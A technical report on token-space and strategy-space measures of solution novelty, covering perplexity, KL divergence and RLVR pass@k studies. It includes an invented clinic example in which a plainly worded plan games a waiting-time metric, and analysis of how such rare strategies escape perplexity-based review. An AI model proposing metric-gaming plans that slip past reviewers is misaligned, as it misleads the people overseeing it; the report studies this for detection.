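# Token-space and strategy-space measures of how novel a found solution is

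## What is being measured and why it matters

Measures of solution novelty describe how far the result of a search is from anything a language model would have produced without the search. Typically, a language model writes candidate programs, proofs or plans, an automatic check scores them, and the model revises the best ones, often over many rounds. The final solution may be a familiar idea with better numbers in it, or it may use an approach the model would almost never have produced on its own. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of distance, and that distance depends on what one compares.

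### The base model and its probabilities

The base model is the language model before the search, or before any further training whose effect is being studied. Many researchers use the term only for a model that has had its initial training on raw text and nothing after. In this report, a chat model also counts if it is the starting point for measuring drift.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for": the model in their illustration gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats the step with the longer text. The probability of a whole response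 follows by multiplication. With x for the prompt and y for a response of n tokens,

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. In the textbook's illustration, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 nats and "that" has a surprisal of 2.53 nats. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

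Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so any long text is extremely improbable, however ordinary it is. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which equals p(y|x) raised to the power −1/n for a text of n tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A 100-token response with a total surprisal of 150 nats has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵ but a perplexity of only about 4.5, which makes it as predictable as an even choice among four or five tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends heavily on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models are safest when both use the same tokenizer.

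These numbers also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting in most systems that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. In the textbook's illustration, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. A response that is rare at one temperature can therefore be even rarer, or fairly common, at another. The definitions above assume a temperature of 1.

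Surprisal and perplexity describe one text. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions. If q is the distribution of responses after search or training and p is that of the base model, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) ln [q(y|x) / p(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all texts y. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from q. It equals zero when the distributions agree and grows as q puts weight on texts that p makes rare. In one special case the two kinds of quantity coincide: if a search returns the same text every time, its KL divergence from the base model is simply the surprisal of that text.

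### What a search adds

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines one widespread kind of search. It has a task with an evaluator that can run and score candidate programs, an archive of candidates, one or more language models that write variations on them, and a procedure that selects which candidates feed the next round. The model usually writes each new program in response to a single request that contains some parent programs and their scores. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026) replaces the single request with an agent that keeps running between evaluations and designs experiments on the candidate program.

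A high final score does not show what produced the improvement. Pelleriti and colleagues list four possibilities: new algorithmic structure, retuning of an existing strategy, recombination of ideas already in the model, and overfitting to the evaluator. The edits they catalogue range from changing one number to replacing a 14-sided polygon with two concentric heptagons. Only the second looks like a new strategy, but either may raise the score by the same amount.

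Search also changes the prompt. After fifty rounds, the prompt contains programs that earlier rounds produced, and the next candidate may be quite likely given those programs but extremely unlikely given only the original task. Since the question is what the model would have proposed unaided, x stands for the original task throughout.

### Why the question arises in AI safety

Strong search may find plans that satisfy a goal in ways nobody intended. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an agent that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace because its scoring formula rates more water higher. He hypothesises that, for most goals that could be written formally, the top-scoring solution lies at an extreme of the solution space that looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that maximising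 some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme value.

Reviewers judge plans mostly by reading them, and plain, readable text may reassure them about a plan unlike anything the model normally suggests. A reliable measure of novelty could be used to flag such a plan for closer inspection even when its wording looks ordinary.

A high novelty score would only be a reason to look harder, since many rare plans are harmless and some harmful ones are common. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how a harmful plan can also closely resemble a known one. If designers penalise a bad plan, the next-best option may be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty.

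### Strategy classes

Surprisal measures how improbable a particular text is, whereas the safety concern is about how a plan works. To measure how improbable a plan is, we can add up the probabilities of all the texts that describe it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) did this for meanings. In its example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 0.9.

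The same construction works for strategies. A strategy is the way a solution works, as distinct from how someone words it. A strategy class c is the set of all texts that carry the same strategy, under a stated rule for what counts as the same. Its strategy probability is

P(c|x) = Σ p(y|x), where the sum runs over every text y in c.

The hard part of this definition is choosing the rule. Kuhn and colleagues count two sentences as equivalent in meaning when each implies the other. That test is too strict for strategies, because a plan with fifteen-minute appointments does not imply a plan with twenty-minute ones, even though both work the same way. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a more suitable rule for mathematics. Two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their techniques, in how they set up the problem,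 or in their viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry.

The word "meaningfully" leaves room for judgement and creates a formal problem. Sameness must be transitive to sort all texts into classes that don't overlap, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. A chain of small changes can break this, because each step may look trivial while the two ends plainly differ. Anyone who computes a strategy probability has to decide where along such a chain one strategy ends and the next begins.

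Nobody can list every text in a class, so researchers sample responses, sort them into classes and count how many fall into each. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples per question were often enough to estimate how uncertain a model is. Detecting rare strategies takes far more samples. If a class has a probability of one in 10,000, 20 samples have about a 0.2% chance of including a member of it.

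### An invented example

Suppose a clinic manager asks a model for a way to cut the average waiting time, which the front-desk software records from check-in to consultation. The base model very often suggests booked appointments and almost never suggests delaying the check-in. Either strategy can be expressed in usual or unusual wording, which gives four cases.

| | Usual wording | Unusual wording |
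|---|---|---|
| Usual strategy: booked appointments | "Offer booked appointments in the busy hours and text patients a reminder the day before." | "Betroth each ailment to its hour, and let a pocket-buzz at yestereve recall the vow." |
| Unusual strategy: late check-in | "Ask patients to wait outside and check them in when a doctor is free to see them." | "Let no name touch the ledger till a healer stands idle; the pavement keeps no clock." |

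Appointments spread arrivals over the day, so patients actually wait less. With late check-in, patients wait as long as before, but the clock starts later, so the recorded time drops close to zero. A hurried manager would pause at either sentence in the right-hand column because of its wording. The plain version of late check-in is the troubling one, because it games the measurement but reads like sensible crowd control.

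"Usual wording" here means low perplexity. The example does not show how low a text's perplexity can be while its strategy class remains improbable, which has to be calculated.

The probability of a strategy depends on the rule for deciding when two plans count as the same, so it means almost nothing unless that rule is stated. In the example, if the rule groups plans that lower the recorded time by the same mechanism, late check-in forms a small class of its own. A looser rule that counts any change to check-in as one strategy would group it with self-service kiosks. If the base model often suggests kiosks, late check-in would then belong to a common class, although neither the plan nor the model has changed.

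### Three meanings of "novel"

The philosopher Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to the girl, even though Shakespeare had it first.

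For a language model, "new to the one who has it" can mean either that a solution is rare for the base model, meaning that its strategy probability is low, or that it is absent from the training data. A solution can meet either condition without the other. A trick that appeared once in an obscure training document may have a tiny probability, while an appointment plan for a clinic that opened last week appears in no training document but is what the model would suggest.

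Whether something is absent from the training data also depends on what one looks for. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, distinguish verbatim novelty from novelty of meaning or syntax, and measure verbatim novelty as the share of a text's token sequences that do not appear in the training corpus. New wording is easy to produce. Of the ten-token sequences that one open model generated, 93% were missing from its training corpus, compared with 98% for human text written after the corpus was collected. Merrill and colleagues therefore treat verbatim novelty as a probable upper bound on novelty of meaning.

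It is hard to establish that a solution is new to human knowledge, because someone may later find an earlier solution in an old paper. Several examples come from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sawhney and Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), used the model to find published solutions to ten problems that an online database had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a later screening of 700 conjectures labelled "open". The screening team classed 13 as addressed, of which five appeared to have new solutions by an AI system and eight already had solutions in the literature.

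People may also know a solution that is missing from a model's training data. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects 110 solved research problems, and for 76 of them the evidence of a solution dates from after 30 June 2026, so a model frozen before July 2026 can attempt them without having seen a solution. Dates alone do not guarantee this, because for 55 of the 110 the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and a later model from the same line as that system has, in effect, already seen the answer.

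This report is about how rare a solution is for the base model. This rarity is practical to study because it requires neither access to the training data nor complete knowledge of the literature. It is also strictly relative to the model. Any receptionist may know the late check-in trick, but it would still count as novel for a model that almost never produces it, and a different base model might produce it often.

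### What one can compare

A measure of this rarity needs something to compare between the found solution and the base model's own proposals, and there are four candidates. The first is the wording, measured by the probabilities that the base model assigns to the plan's tokens. The second is the meaning, which can be compared by turning each plan into a vector of numbers and measuring the distance between vectors, or by asking a language model whether two plans share a strategy. The third is behaviour, which is recorded by running the solution. In a simulated clinic, that might be the share of patients with a booking and the minutes between arrival and check-in. The fourth is the outcome, meaning the state of the world after someone acts on the plan. For the clinic, this would be how long patients wait, on the pavement or indoors, and how many give up and go home.

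## The case for judging novelty by likelihood under the base model

Wording is easier to compare than meaning, behaviour or outcome, because a language model already computes a probability for every token it processes. To score a found solution, a researcher gives the base model the original task followed by the solution, then adds up the surprisal (negative log probability) of each token in the solution. The total is exact for that model, prompt and temperature. If the model reasons before it answers, the scored text has to include the reasoning, because the probability of the final answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

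Computing a text's likelihood takes one pass through the model, about as much compute as reading a prompt of the same length. It works even for texts that no feasible number of samples would include, such as the earlier example of a response with a surprisal of 150 nats. The model also assigns token probabilities to any text, whereas a behaviour descriptor requires something that can be run, which excludes most proofs and business plans.

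Researchers can measure likelihood without deciding what counts as a strategy. Two researchers with the same model, prompt and text will get the same surprisal, even if they would group plans into strategies differently.

A solution's likelihood also sets a lower bound on the probability of its strategy. The probability of a strategy class c includes the probability of every text y in it, so P(c|x) ≥ p(y|x). If a one-line plan has a surprisal of 5 nats, its strategy has a probability of at least 0.67%, however the classes are defined. For long texts, this bound is too low to be useful.

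On tasks with an automatic check, KL divergence can also separate better selection from a change in the solutions themselves. Let s be the probability that the base model p answers a problem correctly, and let q be a trained model that always answers it correctly. A proof by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gives

KL(q‖p) = −ln s + KL(q‖p₊),

where p₊ is the base model's distribution over its correct answers alone. If the base model is right 1% of the time, the first term is 4.6 nats, the price of discarding its wrong answers. The second term is zero if training did nothing more than that. It grows when the trained model favours some correct answers over others, whether they differ in approach or only in wording.

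### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

Researchers have used likelihood in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) enables a model to solve problems that the base model could not, or only to solve the same problems more reliably. In RLVR, a model samples several answers to a problem, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and a parameter update makes the right ones more probable.

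Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A problem with a 1% success rate therefore contributes 0.01 to pass@1 but 0.92 to pass@256. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems a model can solve given many attempts. Researchers draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate each problem's contribution to pass@k as the chance that a random k of the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

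The success probability s is the sum of the text probabilities of all correct responses. A strategy probability has the same form, but it groups responses by strategy instead of by correctness. Grouping by correctness makes pass@k easy to compute but coarse, since two models that solve a problem by entirely different methods get the same credit.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem, and ran similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark,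 the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

In a separate experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others. The scores below are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
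| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the test problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points. Pass@256 doesn't always fall, though. When Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms, three scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model on the test problems at k = 256.

On AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that its starting model had missed.

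These counts concern problems, so Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether the reasoning itself was already present in the base model. They took two AIME 2024 problems, generated 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and scored all of them under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the base model's own answers, which means they were at least as predictable to the base model as most of its own. Yue and colleagues concluded that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model, and that RLVR had only made them easier to sample.

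Two problems and one pair of models are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the test assumes that predictable text expresses a familiar approach. The pass@k results are much broader, and Yue and colleagues tested them against several alternative explanations. One explanation is that a base model given hundreds of attempts simply guesses some answers. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. Another explanation is that the trained model only lacks randomness. Raising its sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its results slightly, but it still scored lower than the base model at large k.

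Yue and colleagues also showed that the test can detect an expansion when there is one. A model of the same size trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. They take this as a sign that such training, called distillation, adds reasoning patterns the base model lacked.

### How rare is "absent"?

The claim that a solution was "already present" needs a threshold. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking every solution is already present. They count a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in a fixed, large number of samples. For each pair of base and trained models, they compute a retention rate, the share of the base model's solved problems that the trained model still solves, and a discovery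 rate, the share of the trained model's solved problems that the base model never solved.

According to the latest version of their paper, they took 256 samples per problem for OLMo-2 and between 1,024 and 8,192 for the other text-only models.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Retention | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 0.94 | 0.015 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
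| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 0.97 | 0.010 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 0.88 | 0.098 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 samples per problem, ProRL's base model solved 28 of 30 problems (93.3%) and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%). The OLMo-2 row looks different partly because it uses only 256 samples per problem. A model may solve a hard problem in one batch of that size and not in the next, so some gains and losses would appear even between two batches from the same model.

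The verdict on one type of puzzle in their tests depends heavily on how many attempts the base model gets. The task is to colour a graph of 20 points so that no two linked points share a colour. ProRL solves 88% of these puzzles at the first attempt, and its base model solves none. The base model reaches 19% with 64 attempts, 76% with 2,048 and 90% with 4,096. A researcher who stopped at 64 attempts would probably conclude that training had created the ability, though the results at 4,096 suggest that it mostly made the ability reliable.

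On other tasks the gap persists over more attempts. In Boxnet, a planning puzzle, the base model solves 34.5% with 16,384 attempts and ProRL solves 49.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest the base model can often do the individual steps but rarely gets all of them right in one response. They also suggest some of ProRL's gain comes from writing answers in the format the checker accepts. ProRL had trained on data from this family of puzzles. The base model's answers needed so much reformatting that the researchers extended the checker's rules to accept them.

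Wu and colleagues also report perplexities, but they measure something different from what Yue and colleagues measured. They scored solutions written by two outside models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, under both ProRL and its base model. On AIME 2024, perplexity rose from 8.76 under the base model to 14.91 under ProRL. Training had made the outside models' solutions less likely under ProRL, which is consistent with a narrowing of its range, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style contribute to the gap. The comparison does not show how unlikely ProRL's own solutions are under the base model, which a measure of novelty requires.

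Earlier versions of the paper also reported that RLVR sometimes raises uncertainty over the next token while making final answers less varied. The latest version keeps this finding for two of the five trained models in that experiment. Wu and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, the average surprisal of a draw from a distribution. In ProRL, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 nats and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 nats. Both entropies fell in the other three models.

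Response length explains part of the puzzle for ProRL. Its average response shrank from 10,422 tokens to 6,479, so multiplying entropy per token by length gives a rough total of 4,600 nats before training and 3,400 after. By that estimate, its responses as a whole became less varied, as its answers did. DAPO-32B wrote much longer responses after training, and its total entropy rose even though its conclusions became less varied.

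### Why coverage shrinks

These losses are surprising given the proof behind the KL formula. If training only shifted probability from wrong answers to right ones, every correct answer would become more likely and pass@k could not fall at any k. Something in how RLVR works in practice must therefore remove correct answers that the base model could produce.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, traced the loss with a token-space measure. They collected correct answers from the base model and tracked how probable these remained as RLVR went on. An update on one problem changes the parameters that the model uses for all of them. For a small learning rate η, an update on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by approximately

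η × K × A,

where A is positive if y was better than average and negative if it was worse, and K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients, which measures how far they depend on the same parameters in the same way. If K is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to another less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

In their experiments with small Qwen and Llama models, the base model's correct answers became steadily less probable during training. Average pass@256 over four benchmarks dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same run, pass@128 tended to fall more when the log-probability of correct answers fell more. This is some evidence for likelihood as a measure, since changes in token probabilities tracked changes in what the model could solve. But the result concerns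 a model's average behaviour over many answers, and it provides little evidence about the score of any single one.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct challenge to the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. It argues that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on about 7,500 problems and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A "non-trivial fraction" of these became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so pass@256 still fell.

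A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so 256 failures do not prove that a solution is out of reach. Yuan and colleagues analyse this sampling noise separately, and their second experiment does not depend on identifying individual problems. RLVR commonly samples eight answers per problem at each update. If even one is correct, the estimated success rate is at least 1/8, and at that rate the probability of failing all 256 attempts is about 10⁻¹⁵ or less. Further training on such a problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still harm performance on other problems. When Yuan and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no success in eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

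A training method built on this idea skips problems that the model already solves often enough. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On three larger benchmarks, the change was between zero and 0.4 points, whereas standard methods had lost several points on the harder two. These gains are small, and they come from one training set and models of one size.

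When all eight sampled answers are wrong, an update can only make those answers less likely. The correct answers that become more likely as a result must draw on something already in the model's distribution, however unlikely it was. Yue and colleagues would presumably call the gain better sampling, while Yuan and colleagues call it an expansion of what the model can solve.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) locates the losses in "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has at least a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. That 40% threshold corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. Even at a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Common RLVR methods compare the answers within a group, so the model learns almost nothing from a group in which all are wrong.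 Meanwhile, updates on easier problems keep changing the shared parameters, and the rare correct answer may become too improbable to sample before any update has reinforced it.

Zhou tested this account by protecting the vulnerable problems, those for which eight samples from the base model include no correct answer. For these, the method drops the usual update and penalises the trained model for moving away from the base model's token probabilities. In three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this improved both pass@1 and high-k coverage over ordinary training. A diagnostic study of 3,000 problems found that ordinary training caused losses on boundary problems, while the protected runs kept rare correct answers. Zhou does not claim that the method discovers solutions the base model lacks.

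Zhou's advice about problems with no success in eight samples is nearly the opposite of Yuan and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues prioritize training on these problems, while Zhou shields them from training. The two results are compatible if most of the damage comes from updates on other problems, as negative interference would predict, because Yuan and colleagues reduce those updates and Zhou limits their effect.

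The disagreement over whether RLVR finds anything "new" shrinks considerably if we treat novelty as a matter of degree. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The base model could already solve the problem, but rarely, and training made success 100 times more likely, an increase of 4.6 nats in log-probability. Perhaps the best argument for measuring novelty by likelihood is that it captures this change without a cut-off between old and new. But studies so far have mostly estimated the probability of solving a problem at all, so they don't show how likely the base model was to solve it in a particular way.

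### N-gram novelty

Likelihood compares a solution with a model, but one can also compare the solution with the model's training text. Merrill and colleagues did this when they measured verbatim novelty, also called n-gram novelty (an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens). Like surprisal, this measure is exact and involves no judgement about strategies, but it requires a searchable copy of the training data, which most commercial developers do not release.

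N-gram novelty also does not account for the task. The phrase "wait outside" might occur in thousands of notices from clinics and restaurants, so a plan for late check-in could be mostly familiar sequences even if the model almost never suggests it as a way to cut waiting times. An ordinary plan for booked appointments could score higher just because its exact wording was new.

The score also depends heavily on n. Nearly every pair of tokens in fluent text occurs somewhere in a large corpus, but most ten-token sequences are new, as Merrill and colleagues found for ordinary model output. The measure is most informative when a solution scores low at a large n, because long matches with the training data are good evidence that the model copied part of the solution. The base model's probabilities alone would not establish this.

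## Whether likely text can carry an unlikely strategy

Text whose tokens are predictable on average can carry a strategy that the base model would almost never propose. Perplexity measures this average, so a rare strategy barely raises it in a long text. A text that is probable as a whole cannot carry such a strategy, because the strategy is at least as probable as the text.

For a text y in strategy class c, the total surprisal splits into two parts:

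−ln p(y|x) = −ln P(c|x) − ln p(y|c, x).

The term with P(c|x) is the surprisal of the strategy. The last term is the surprisal of the wording given the strategy, where "wording" covers every detail that the rule for sameness ignores, such as whether appointments last fifteen or twenty minutes. Longer text increases the wording term but not necessarily the strategy term.

### What averaging hides

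Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token plan with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, or 500 nats in total. That average is close to what Wu and colleagues measured for ProRL and its base model. Then suppose the plan uses a strategy with a probability of one in a million, while the rest of the text is as predictable as before. The choice of strategy adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which raises the total to 513.8 nats and the perplexity from about 1.65 to 1.67.

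Using total surprisal instead of perplexity doesn't help much, because ordinary texts also vary in their totals. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove that the logarithm of the perplexity of a long text drawn from a language model approaches the average entropy of the distributions that produced its tokens. They also derive the size of the remaining deviation, which for the total is the square root of the summed variances of the token surprisals. If token surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the total for 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32 nats. The rare strategy adds 13.8 nats, less than half of that, so a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary plans would flag only about 11% of plans with the one-in-a-million strategy.

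The same rare choice is easier to see in a shorter text. In the table below, surprisals are in nats, and the perplexity without the rare choice is always 1.65.

| Length in tokens | Total without the rare choice | Total with it | Perplexity with it | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 23.8 | 3.29 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 63.8 | 1.89 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 513.8 | 1.67 | 32 |
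| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,013.8 | 1.65 | 100 |

The assumed standard deviation of 1 nat fits evidence that a few tokens account for most of the uncertainty in model text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) sampled a million tokens of model reasoning and found that the 80th percentile of their entropy was 0.672. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. If one token in five had a surprisal of 2.5 nats and the others had none, the average would be 0.5 nats and the standard deviation exactly 1 nat. The assumption that tokens are independent is weaker, because an unusual style makes many tokens more surprising at once. Real totals therefore probably vary by more than 32 nats.

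The theorem also explains why the rest of the plan reveals so little about how unlikely the strategy was. Once the model has committed to late check-in, however unlikely that was, it samples the remaining text from its own distribution given what came before, so the perplexity of that text settles near the average entropy along that path. The low perplexities that Yue and colleagues found in a trained model's answers therefore do not establish that the approaches were familiar.

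*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises a similar objection to choosing training examples by average entropy, because a solution that gets through several difficult forks may score about the same as a straightforward one. Looking for the single most surprising token can help if the model chose its strategy at one token, but often no single token determines the strategy. If one did, it would have a surprisal of 13.8 nats and would stand out in most texts.

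### Rare plans without a surprising token

Six independent choices, each with a probability of one in ten, have a joint probability of one in a million. Each adds only 2.3 nats, less than the word "that" in the textbook illustration at the start of this report. In the clinic example, a model might well suggest letting patients wait outside, texting them when a room is free, or registering them at the consulting-room door. A plan that combines all three amounts to late check-in, because timing starts only after the patient has finished waiting.

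A search can assemble such a combination quickly. Suppose it samples 20 revisions per round, each with a 10% chance of adding the next of the six choices, and the check reliably picks out one that does. The chance that at least one of the 20 adds the choice is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so the chance of succeeding six rounds in a row, using 120 samples in total, is about 46%. If the model wrote 120 plans from scratch instead, the chance that any of them contained all six choices would be about 0.01%. The 46% figure depends on partial combinations scoring better than none, which is not true of every task.

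The final plan y looks ordinary when scored with the previous draft d in the prompt, because most of its tokens copy d and the one new choice adds only 2.3 nats of surprisal. If the prompt contains only the original task x, all six choices count, and together they add 13.8 nats. The smaller figure is easy to report by mistake, because the model computes p(y|x, d) while it writes the revision, and p(y|x) takes a separate pass. Even the total from that separate pass includes surprisal from the wording, which can make the 13.8 nats hard to detect.

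### Odd wording for an ordinary strategy

The wording part can also make a familiar strategy look novel. The earlier example, "Betroth each ailment to its hour", proposed booked appointments in odd wording. If that sentence has 25 tokens at 4 nats each for the wording, and the base model proposes booked appointments half the time, the total is about 101 nats and the perplexity about 56. In a plain 25-token sentence about late check-in, the wording might contribute 1.5 nats per token and the strategy 13.8 nats, for a total of about 51 nats and a perplexity of about 8. Both measures rank the appointment plan as more novel, although its strategy is 500,000 times as probable.

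Ordinary prose has a milder version of this problem. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may be uncertain between "company" and "company's" when the choice makes no substantive difference. To find real decision points, its method substitutes a different token at each uncertain position, lets the model continue, and checks how much the substitution mattered.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty within a single next-token distribution by dividing the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens, such as connectives and formatting, and content tokens. In its constructed example, at one position, the model could use any of several connectives, but the content that follows is nearly settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. At another position, the model is unlikely to write a connective, but the content entropy is 1.34 nats. Entropy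 over the full vocabulary mixes the two. Excluding connectives from a novelty score would remove some of the effect of wording, but some would remain because content words have synonyms too.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) found that token-level and strategy-level variety can move in opposite directions. Wang, Xu and colleagues collected phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. These groups include phrases that direct the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach", rather than calculations. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of the remaining tokens fell and pulled down the overall average, which on its own would suggest that the models were exploring less. But the variety of the directing phrases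 rose steadily in the Qwen models and eventually rose in Llama.

A directing phrase marks a move in the reasoning, such as going back to check a condition. This is indirect evidence about strategies, because two solutions may contain different moves but use the same method.

### A few tokens can change the result

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, tested how many token choices account for the gains from RLVR. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two versions of it trained by RLVR, one using the SimpleRL recipe and the other using DAPO, which permits larger changes. At each position, they compared the base model's next-token distribution with each trained version's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and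 more than 83% for DAPO.

They then had one model write a response, with the other model choosing the token wherever the divergence exceeded a small threshold. In the table, "trained into base" means the base model wrote the response and the trained model supplied the tokens at those positions. The counts leave out swaps that produced the same token.

| Test set and recipe | Swap | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
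|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | trained into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base into trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | trained into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | base into trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | trained into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | above 14% |
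| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base into trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | trained into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base into trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | below 4.5% |

Changing at most about a tenth of the tokens was therefore enough to produce or erase essentially the whole gain. Random swaps barely improved accuracy, so the choice of positions and tokens matters.

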